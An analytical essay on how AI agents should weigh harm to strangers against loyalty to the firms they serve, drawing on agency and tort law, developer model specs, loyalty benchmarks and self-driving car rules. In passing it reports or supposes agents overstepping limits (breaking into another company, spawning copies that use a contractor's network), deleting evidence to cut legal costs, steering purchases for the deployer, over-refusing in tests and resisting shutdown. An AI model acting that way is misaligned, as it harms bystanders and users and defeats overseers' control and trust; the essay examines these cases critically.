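Kauppinen puts his rule about responsibility ahead of minimising harm. If a self-driving minibus carrying five careful adults were heading for Janey, the rule, taken literally, would send all five into the ravine. That seems wrong when each of them is barely liable. But the rule is presumptive and allows for degrees, so the number of people at risk can reasonably count for more as liability falls. If the 4/5 and 1/5 in his lottery were treated as a ratio, Janey's safety would have four times the weight of a careful user's, enough to outweigh the safety of three riders but not five. Kauppinen doesn't use the fractions this way, and four is no better supported as a weight than as odds. Still, some limit on how many careful users must give way to one bystander is more plausible than none.

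In most crashes, the expected harms are less evenly balanced than in Jerry's. A rider has a seat belt, airbags and a steel frame, while a pedestrian has no protection, so the path that does the least harm overall will often put more of the risk on the rider. Minimising harm and holding the rider responsible then support the same choice, and the argument about liability matters mainly when the expected harms are close.

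Insisting on fairness can still put innocent people at risk. Kauppinen doubts that cars will soon be able to tell reckless people from unlucky ones, and suggests that humans might have to take over where collisions with other people are likely. He accepts that this would probably cause more accidents overall, though he thinks it would save some innocent lives. But the extra accidents would also harm innocent people, and a pedestrian on a crowded pavement has little reason to prefer a driver who is better at recognising recklessness if that driver is also more likely to hit her.

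## How far should an agent favour the person it serves over strangers?

Kauppinen's programmer has no special duty to the driver or the sunbather. An AI agent that works for a firm is in a different position, because the firm chose it, pays for it and expects it to take the firm's side.

People would delegate very little if they could not expect loyalty from their agents. Someone who sells a car through an agent has to tell the agent the lowest price they would accept, and would be foolish to do so if the agent might pass it on to buyers. The duty of loyalty in agency law guards against this. Under that duty, as Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a human agent may not profit personally from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's purposes. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent sent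 to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference. The duty also means the principal does not have to forbid every such trick in advance.

An AI agent has no use for extra money, but the company that runs it does. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $450 and $425, and buys it at the higher price because its deployer has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. This is a good reason to want agents that are loyal to the user over the deployer, but it doesn't show that they should favour the user over strangers.

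### Where loyalty stops

Under section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a human agent is liable for their own torts even if they were following instructions. The caretaker who untied Ploof's sloop could not have defeated a claim by pointing out that he worked for Putnam. Loyalty requires an agent to put the principal's interests above the agent's own, but it doesn't give the agent or the principal a right to injure strangers.

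Delegation can put outsiders at risk. Kolt cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who points out that a business with agents does more, which exposes the public to more danger, and that agents may do things an owner would not. Both points apply strongly to software agents. A firm that can start fifty of them in a minute will probably do more of everything, including things that are harmless only in small amounts.

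Computer scientists have mostly worked with a simpler picture of a user, an agent and a task. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the Restatement's remark that agency usually involves three parties, and argue that developers should train agents in loyalty. In their earlier paper, they also wanted agents to disclose whom they act for, so that a seller knows who is buying. Both proposals are sensible, but they are designed with third parties who deal with the agent in mind. The dental clinic never deals with the firm's agent, so it would gain little from either.

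Kolt's criticism is broader. An agent that reliably serves one person may do so at everyone else's expense, for example by running an online shop that charges unfair prices or stocks products that badly damage the environment. Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, and points out that the law already requires some trustees to treat several beneficiaries impartially. But a trustee has to work for each beneficiary. The clinic only needs the agent not to harm it, so the limit in tort law is a better model.

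The limit works on humans partly because they fear being sued. Kolt warns against giving software the same fear. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. So an agent's concern for strangers has to come from something else, such as its developers' instructions and training.

### What developers tell their models

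Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". If a customer's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude must try to do whatever is most beneficial.

Anthropic generally considers direct harm worse than harm that another person freely chooses to do with Claude's help, so a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class that a burglar attends. It also holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts on its own judgement than when it does what somebody asked. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted acts worse than one who does so on the client's instructions, though Anthropic allows that both may have done wrong.

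Both distinctions count against the overnight burst. The firm asked for its records by Monday but didn't say how to move them, so the agent would be choosing the method itself. It would also cause the outage directly. If the firm had ordered the burst, the agent would have a partial excuse.

The contractor comparison is imperfect, however, because a building code specifies how thick a fire door must be, but no code specifies how much of a shared server an agent may use. "Most beneficial" doesn't settle how much the firm should spend to spare the clinic a small chance of losing a morning.

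OpenAI's rules for its models are firmer but cover less. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. The highest level, root, consists mostly of prohibitions that no user or developer can override. They cover conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm to people or break the law. Below that level, a model should generally do what developers and users ask, unless the request falls into a category that requires refusal or a safer answer. The root rules would seem to cover the chemical plant, where people could be hurt. The clinic's outage is not a physical injury, and causing it is not obviously illegal, so the model would probably have to obey if the firm insisted on the burst.

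The clinic has more protection if the firm leaves the method open. OpenAI wants models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made to the Model Spec in August 2026 on matters such as teenagers and false premises, but none on harm to strangers.

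OpenAI has a rule that a model should do nothing when two root principles conflict. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. For example, it is a poor default for an agent in charge of an overheating reactor, because the reaction continues while the agent does nothing.

A user can accept a risk for himself but not for the clinic. OpenAI doesn't let users take whatever risks they like, even when nobody else is in danger. It wants to maximise their autonomy only as far as is safe and feasible, and it lists instructions for self-harm alongside help with violence as examples of what a model might wrongly provide. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The same test would work quite well for other risks. The clinic hasn't consented to the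 burst, and it probably wouldn't if it understood the plan, unless the firm offered something in return.

### Training and testing for loyalty

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) measures how well agents take their principal's side in 75 test conversations, where the agent represents one person and talks to another. In one, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller has told it privately that she would accept $12,000, and the buyer keeps pressing for the lowest price. The agent fails if it reveals that figure, gives in to pressure or hints that the seller is desperate. It also fails if it becomes so guarded that it refuses the seller's reasonable requests.

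Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core set of 36 conversations, with and without instructions about loyalty. Nine models failed less than 20 percent of the time. GPT-5 failed 71 percent of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 75 percent, almost always by refusing to do things they should have done. A prompt with seven rules, which told the agent to treat the other party as a stranger it couldn't verify, cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 percent. But it led to more failures in models that already refused too often. GPT-5-mini's failure rate, for example, rose from 44 to 76 percent.

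Li and Shi call these failures "harm", but they mean harm to the principal. What the buyer loses doesn't affect the score. The nearest thing to concern for outsiders is a group of conversations about other people's secrets, where an agent fails if, for instance, it names the other witnesses to an incident. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills by phone, so an interest in the customer's side is natural.)

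In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to be loyal as well as testing their loyalty. They wrote 10,298 examples covering bargaining, complaints, applications, financial advice and similar tasks. In the bargaining examples, a second model plays the opponent and tries to infer private facts about the person the agent serves from the agent's reply. The agent's reward is its progress on the task minus half its leakage, which is the share of those facts the opponent can recover, weighted by how damaging each one is. After training, leakage fell from 37 to 6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 57 to 13 percent in another model of the same size, and both also did better at the task.

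The reward has no term for the opponent's losses. Huang and colleagues write that the welfare of third parties and the duty to tell the truth take precedence over loyalty, and they did check for lying. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1 percent contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. That is reassuring about honesty, but the researchers left out situations in which the law requires disclosure, so the results can't show whether a loyal agent would volunteer a fact that its principal wanted to hide and the other party had a right to know.

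An example that Li and Shi take from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that loyalty training can go wrong. Anthropic found that training the previous version in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had unintentionally made it less honest. Without that training, the new version was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. One case doesn't prove that loyalty and honesty always conflict, but a developer that tests only whether an agent gets good deals could easily miss the harm to the people on the other side.

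### Hard bargaining and real danger

Making the agent count every loss to the other side would be the wrong way to fix this. Suppose the car's buyer would pay up to $14,000. Any price between $12,000 and $14,000 leaves the two of them $2,000 better off in total, and a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. An agent that gave the buyer's dollars the same weight as the seller's would have no reason to prefer one price to another. If it gave strangers extra weight, as Kauppinen's argument might require for injuries, it would sell the car for $12,000, and nobody would hire it.

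Economists call a loss of this kind a pecuniary externality. It comes about through prices or competition, and somebody else gains roughly what the loser loses. Buying the last ticket to a concert is similar, since one fan gets in and another stays at home. People mostly can't recover such losses under tort law. In an English case from 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees, and the court held that they had no claim. A competitor can be liable for using fraud, threats or other unlawful means.

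An outage at the clinic is different, even though the clinic also loses only money and time. Nobody gains the appointments it loses, and it never entered into a bargain or contest with the firm, whereas a car buyer knows that the seller wants a high price. So an agent should ask whether a loss is simply another person's gain in a contest with accepted rules. It shouldn't disregard a loss just because it is financial rather than physical, although negligence law comes close to doing so.

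Kolt's two examples differ in whether someone gains what others lose. High prices in an online shop mostly move money from customers to the owner, and consumer law can determine when they are unfair. Environmental damage makes people worse off without giving anybody a matching gain, so an agent should take it into account.

The same task can involve both kinds of loss. An agent may try to buy the last ticket, but it shouldn't send so many requests that it crashes the ticket site for everyone else. The car seller may reasonably tell her agent to keep quiet about her lowest price, but if she tells it to hide failing brakes, she is asking it to endanger the buyer and pedestrians. Both facts are private, and revealing either would lower the price, so a reward that penalises leaks could teach an agent to hide both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that what an agent must disclose still needs to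 be tested separately.

### Gambling with other people's interests

An agent that counts a stranger's possible loss still has to decide how cautious to be about it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The new place takes no reservations, and each has about a 50 percent chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books a table at the mediocre one. They agree about the values and the probabilities, so they differ only in their attitude to risk.

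Expected harm doesn't account for this attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and her co-authors compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would consider them equally good.

They describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. As a proxy, the agent copies its user's attitude, so Nate's agent queues and Kate's agent books. As an off-the-shelf tool, it has an attitude that the developer has chosen or tightly limited. The proxy seems right for dinner, because Nate is the one who may go hungry, but it seems wrong for the clinic. If one way of moving the firm's records is certain to cost the clinic £10 in wasted time, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing it £10,000, the expected harm is £10 either way. A bold owner might accept the second method, but the clinic would bear the £10,000 loss.

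Clatterbuck and colleagues worry about agents that copy reckless users, but cautious users can endanger strangers too. A firm that is very afraid of losing data might want its agent to keep five full copies on the shared server during the move. This makes the firm safer, but it also makes the disk more likely to fill up and take the clinic offline. An agent that copied the firm's caution would apply it only to the firm's data.

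It therefore seems best for the agent to apply the principal's attitude to risk when weighing risks to the principal, and a cautious default set by the developer when weighing risks to anyone else. Clatterbuck and colleagues report strong evidence that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations, so a stranger whom the agent can't ask would probably want some caution.

The agent shouldn't copy strangers' attitudes to risk entirely, though. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous set of choices in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. They will give up a lot for certainty, but an extra 1 percent chance of getting nothing bothers them much less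 when they are already gambling. An agent that followed this pattern would protect people who were completely safe and impose its risks on people who already faced a lot of risk. A default that gives extra weight to very bad outcomes, whoever might suffer them, would avoid this.

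## Should the rule sit inside the agent or in the liability of the people behind it?

A developer that sells agents to firms has little to gain from making those agents careful about bystanders, such as a dental clinic that isn't its customer. Courts could give it a reason by making developers and users pay for the harm their agents do, and leave it to them to build and instruct the agents well. The rule could instead sit inside the agent, which could be told to keep its principal's legal costs as low as possible. Or the agent could follow the standard that the law sets for people, whether or not anyone is likely to sue.

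### Making developers and users pay

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) relies mainly on lawsuits. It proposes making developers strictly liable for certain AI harms, so a victim wouldn't have to identify the precaution the company had missed. A company that expects to pay for these harms has a reason to spend more on safety and release powerful models more slowly.

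Ordinary damages can't have this effect for the worst outcomes. A company can pay no more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no courts to sue in. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a user tells an agent to make money, and it breaks into strangers' bank accounts. If the same flaw could have led to a disaster too big for any insurer to cover, the developer would repay the stolen money and also pay a sum for the risk of that disaster. The developer would owe this extra sum only to the extent that precautions against the theft would also have made the disaster less likely.

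American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur, so a legislature would probably have to change the rule. The legislature could also require developers to buy liability insurance. A company could then train or release a dangerous model only after persuading an insurer to cover it.

The scheme depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, the developer will have paid nothing in advance. A developer could also learn to suppress the small accidents without fixing the flaw that causes them.

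Ramakrishnan defends negligence and thinks Weil underrates it. According to Weil, a negligence claim fails if no known precaution could have prevented what the model did. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Lord Reid wrote in a 1951 English case that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. An American court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

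Courts rarely question how much people drive, and few judges would let a jury hold a truck driver negligent for taking a prettier route. Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms, which accept driving but don't accept releasing a dangerous model merely because nobody knows how to fix it. This argument seems right for a model that steals or encourages a suicide. It is less reassuring for everyday agents, because people may come to accept their occasional outages as they accept traffic.

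Strict liability and negligence can both discourage companies from finding out how dangerous their products are. A developer that tests a model can use the results to show that it took care. But the same results may help a victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing in AI because the companies hold most of the expertise and society depends on them to discover the risks.

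The threat of a lawsuit can even encourage a company to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, though this is the more dangerous way to release it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, its logs can show who used it for a cyberattack. Once the weights are public, victims will find it much harder to show which model the attacker used. Weil's extra damages wouldn't depend on recklessness, so they would penalise a company less for knowing about a risk. Still, research that links a small flaw to a possible disaster would increase those damages.

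Limited assets distort a company's choices too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars of property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it some reason, because the safer release might persuade a jury that it was careful. But under any liability rule, a company that already expects a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

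Legislatures could repair some of this by raising damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or by making directors personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, and wants officials or independent experts to check developers' precautions before anyone gets hurt. (In a 2024 newspaper article he had thought that detailed regulation might be premature.)

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that many victims will never sue. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and lawsuits can take years. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the central policy problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. That is a good reason to have liability, but liability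 doesn't help a victim who can't find the defendant or whose defendant can't pay.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers and some other businesses liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

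This is narrower than the strict liability for blasting, because the product must have a defect. Courts may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may exclude this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany generally keeps it. This difference could decide a case about an agent that failed in a way nobody had seen before.

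*Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. Consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Neither rule helps the dental clinic much, because it is a business that has lost a morning's work. The Directive is also aimed at those who make and supply the product, so a firm that only uses an agent would not normally have to pay under it.

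National laws are behind schedule. Around August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

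The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. One Green member wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that recent incidents with agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested a liability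 framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In the United States, victims mostly depend on state tort law and usually have to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan reports that state and federal legislators have begun to consider liability statutes for AI developers, and to pass some, mostly aimed at harms such as chatbot-induced suicides. One California law stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Another, SB 53, requires frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Yao points out that neither law settles how a user and a developer should share responsibility when an agent causes harm.

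The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed that states go much further. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, allow class actions, bar companies from forcing victims into private arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after they discover the injury.

### Telling the agent to minimise the legal bill

An agent does something useful when it estimates what an act might cost its principal in court, since a human manager would want to know that. The problem arises if harm to strangers affects the agent's choice only through this estimate. The law then works as a price for hurting people, and that price is often too low.

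Suppose an agent runs the chemical plant, and changing the reactor's settings quickly instead of slowly would save the plant £30,000. The quick change also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a slow leak that would do £10 million of damage to the neighbours' land and wells. The expected harm is £100,000, more than three times the saving. But suppose the neighbours have only a 50 percent chance of tracing the leak to the plant, and the company that runs it owns only £4 million. Its expected legal bill is then

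0.01 × 0.5 × £4 million = £20,000.

An agent that minimises the company's total costs will choose the quick change, which leaves the company £10,000 better off on average.

The chance of escaping detection halves the company's expected bill, and the limit on its assets cuts the remainder by 60 percent. Doubling the damages in the cases courts catch, to make up for those they miss, would achieve nothing here because the company can't pay even the undoubled sum. If the leak could do £50 million of damage instead of £10 million, the expected bill would still be £20,000. Compulsory insurance would help if the policy covered the whole loss and the insurer charged more for risky methods.

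The calculation also gives the company a reason to hide evidence. If deleting some sensor records cut the neighbours' chance of proving their case to 10 percent, the expected bill would fall to £4,000, saving the company £16,000. A human manager might refuse out of decency or fear of prison, but an agent with no objective beyond the company's financial gain would have no reason to refuse unless the deletion itself exposed the company to a large enough penalty.

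Even with better courts and richer defendants, the law would leave out some harms, such as the clinic's lost morning. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Under orthodox negligence doctrine, a developer who carelessly released that model owes the stranger nothing, because the loss is purely economic. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic losses when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. That would help the victim of the fraud, but probably not the clinic.

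### Following the law directly

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, has argued that an agent should follow the law instead of estimating what its principal might have to pay for breaking it. To make that estimate, the agent already has to work out whether its act would be unlawful, and the simplest course is then not to do the act if it is. This also removes the reward for concealment, because deleting the sensor records lowers the expected payment but doesn't make an unlawful act lawful.

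O'Keefe adds that an AI agent that considered only its principal's liability would be under fewer constraints than a human agent, who is also liable for their own torts. The principal's liability may also be hard to estimate, since lawyers still disagree about when a principal is liable for an AI agent's acts.

The argument is simplest for prohibitions. An agent can obey a rule against breaking into other people's computers by not breaking in. It can't obey strict liability in advance, because strict liability only requires payment after the harm. But it can adopt the reasoning behind strict liability by counting the whole expected harm as a cost. At the chemical plant, the agent would compare the £30,000 saving with £100,000 of expected harm and change the settings slowly.

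Negligence gives the agent a standard to follow, but a vague one, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for software. One proposal is to compare an agent's error rate with that of careful humans doing the same work. Ramakrishnan objects that this becomes circular once most doctors, for instance, rely on the same diagnostic model. There may also be no human to compare with, as when an AI assistant that runs every system in a house burns it down. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should judge the developer's care, not the model's. That lets a court avoid defining reasonable care for software, but an agent in the middle of a task still has to decide how careful to be.

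Kolt and colleagues divide legal alignment, the broader project of building law into AI systems, into three pathways:

- An AI system can follow the content of legal rules, as if it were a person to whom they applied.
- It can borrow the methods that lawyers use to interpret rules, such as reasoning from earlier cases, when no rule clearly fits.
- Its designers can use legal concepts as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable, trustworthy and cooperative. The duty of loyalty that Desai and Riedl take from agency law looks like an example.

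The first pathway leaves the designer with many decisions. If the firm is in Texas, the server is in Ireland and the clinic is in Finland, the designer has to decide which country's law the agent should follow. The designer also has to choose the relevant areas of law and decide whether a high probability of compliance is enough or the system needs a formal guarantee. Kolt and colleagues see some official support for the approach in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

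The second pathway matters when good judges disagree. Two federal judges applied the same six factors in section 520 to a leaking tank car and reached opposite conclusions, so an agent couldn't determine from that text alone whether a reactor was abnormally dangerous. Legal methods could help it identify the relevant facts, but they couldn't guarantee the answer.

Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as only a "lower bound" that other kinds of alignment should add to, and say that it can't replace legal regulation of the companies that build and use AI. The clinic shows why other kinds of alignment matter, since an agent that follows the law perfectly may still be free to run the overnight burst. To protect the clinic, the agent has to apply the reasoning of strict liability to a loss that strict liability doesn't cover.

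A rule inside the agent also can't do everything that liability requires of a developer. Suppose a company can stop criminals from misusing a hacking tool either by training its model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking customers' identities before giving them access. Ramakrishnan points out that if the company were liable for the model's own carelessness, it would have some reason to prefer the training, even if the identity checks worked better. Liability for the company's whole conduct avoids this bias. It also gives the company a financial reason to train the model well and some victims a way to recover their losses.

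### Making the agent itself answer for harm

*How to Count AIs* begins its case for holding agents themselves accountable with a story set in 2030. A user lets an agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them decided to do this. The user knew nothing about it and could hardly have supervised every step.

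The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own but AI agents run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. An agent would need a secure digital certificate to act for an A-corp, so every valid act could be traced to the A-corp and its human owners. If the A-corp injured someone, it would pay damages, leaving its agents fewer resources for their goals. The agents would therefore take precautions even if none of them cared about the law.

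Penalizing an agent directly has an advantage over training it to follow the law, because the training may fail. An agent that only appears to respect legal rules might still respond to the threat of losing its computing power. The agent doesn't need to be conscious for this to work, but it needs fairly stable goals, and the penalty has to reach the agents that made the decision.

But a threat of this kind again puts a price on breaking the law. An A-corp that owned £4 million and had an even chance of escaping detection would face the same expected bill as the chemical plant and have the same reason to change the reactor's settings quickly. Its managers would also want to protect its assets, which is the conflict of interest that Kolt warned about when software has its own money. *How to Count AIs* predicts that competition will eliminate A-corps that manage themselves badly, but a badly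 run A-corp could injure many bystanders before it went bankrupt. An A-corp therefore seems more useful as a backstop for agents whose training has failed than as a replacement for the training.

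## How have self-driving cars been told to divide risk?

Germany and the European Union have written rules on how self-driving cars should divide danger between the people they serve and everyone else. Engineers have put similar rules into software and tested them in thousands of simulated drives.

### The German bystander rule

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives. The commission published twenty rules in 2017. For accidents that a car can no longer avoid, Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and it forbids "offsetting" victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and parties "involved in the generation of mobility risks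 must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

That last sentence is less demanding than Kauppinen's rule, under which a car would drive its careful user into a ravine to avoid killing a sunbather. The commission holds that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid hitting them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver could choose to die, but a programmer who had the car do this would be making that choice for somebody else.

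Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, discussed a similar case in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. He said the car can only brake as effectively as possible. So it may not swerve into a sunbather to save its user, but it apparently need not swerve away from her if that would kill the user. Who is put at risk then depends largely on the direction the car is already heading.

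The commission lets cars be programmed to reduce the number of victims but bans offsetting victims against one another, and these rules are hard to reconcile. It starts from a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, even by shooting down a hijacked plane. It then argues that programming a car is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, much as a vaccination programme is even though the vaccine will harm a few people.

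Although this seems to justify steering towards one person instead of three, the commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it adds that if several lives are already in imminent danger, it may be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. It admits that its members could not agree on this.

The statements fit together better if they concern different people. On that reading, a car may try to hit as few as possible of the people it already threatens, but it may not endanger anyone else to do so. The vaccination argument supports this distinction. All road users gain from a rule that keeps the number of victims low, but someone sitting in a park gains much less from a rule that lets cars leave the road to spare a larger group on it.

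### What the law kept

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021. It requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life above everything else. If the car can't avoid endangering somebody's life, it may not use personal characteristics to choose whom to endanger. But the Act contains neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the sentence protecting uninvolved people, and it doesn't explicitly require a car to save the larger number. A manufacturer could probably comply whether or not it programmed its cars to swerve away from three people and towards one.

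A decree of June 2022 restored part of the protection for bystanders, after a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the decree, a car that can save its occupants only by endangering other people in traffic or uninvolved third parties must not rank those people's protection below that of its occupants. An EU regulation of August 2022 has almost the same rule for fully automated vehicles, and adds that they should take the vulnerability of other road users into account.

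These rules require equal treatment, which is weaker than the commission's bystander rule. A car that treats everyone equally might still swerve at one pedestrian on the pavement to save two people inside, which the commission's rule would forbid. The weaker rule is easier to apply, because the car doesn't need to work out who helped to generate the risk. That is unclear for a cyclist, for instance, or for a child who has run into the road after a ball.

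### Turning fairness into a cost

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that divides risk by explicit rules. The planner generates many possible trajectories (paths with a speed at each point) for the next couple of seconds, scores them, follows the best one briefly and then starts again.

For each trajectory and each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will be and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this change is

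Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg and moving at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash records turns the change in speed into a harm score, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The score leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

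The planner then rejects any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one exists. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes when no limit is set but stays behind the scooter when the limit is one in ten million.

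Each remaining trajectory gets a cost for risk, a cost for lost time and a cost for discomfort, and the car takes the one with the lowest total. If no trajectory is within the limit, only risk counts. For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ, the risk cost is

w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M − (w_B / n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ.

The letters w are weights, and the other terms are:

- B, the average risk to all road users;
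- E, the average difference in risk between any two of them;
- M, the worst harm that anyone could suffer on that trajectory, however unlikely it is;
- rᵢ, the responsibility of person i, which can be 0 or more but must stay below 1.

Since B is the sum of everyone's risk divided by n, the first and last terms combine into (w_B / n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ. So if a pedestrian's responsibility is 0.3, the planner counts only 70 percent of their risk in the average.

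### How the planner assigns responsibility

A road user can become responsible by breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area each person could reach without breaking one, and if a possible collision lies outside that area, it assigns them responsibility for avoiding it. A driver can also be responsible because they had better options, like someone who runs into the car ahead. Everyone in a motor vehicle also gets a small responsibility, however well they drive, because heavy and fast vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

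Geisslinger and colleagues link this last kind to strict liability. The comparison is fair, since a careful motorist loses some protection merely for creating a risk that a pedestrian doesn't. But the planner acts before the accident and doesn't compensate anyone afterwards. The effect could also be very small. A responsibility of 0.1 for the car's user would give a pedestrian's risk about 1.1 times as much weight as the user's. The user's responsibility would have to be 0.75 to give the pedestrian's risk four times as much weight, which is one way to read the odds in Kauppinen's lottery. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values to future research.

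Assigning a pedestrian more responsibility can change which trajectory the car chooses. Suppose one trajectory gives the pedestrian 4 units of risk and the car's user 1, while another gives the pedestrian 2 and the user 2.5. The second has the lower total, 4.5 against 5. If the pedestrian crossed on a red light and has a responsibility of 0.5, their risk counts for half, and the totals become 3 for the first trajectory and 3.5 for the second. A car that considers only average risk would then take the first trajectory, which doubles the pedestrian's risk from 2 units to 4.

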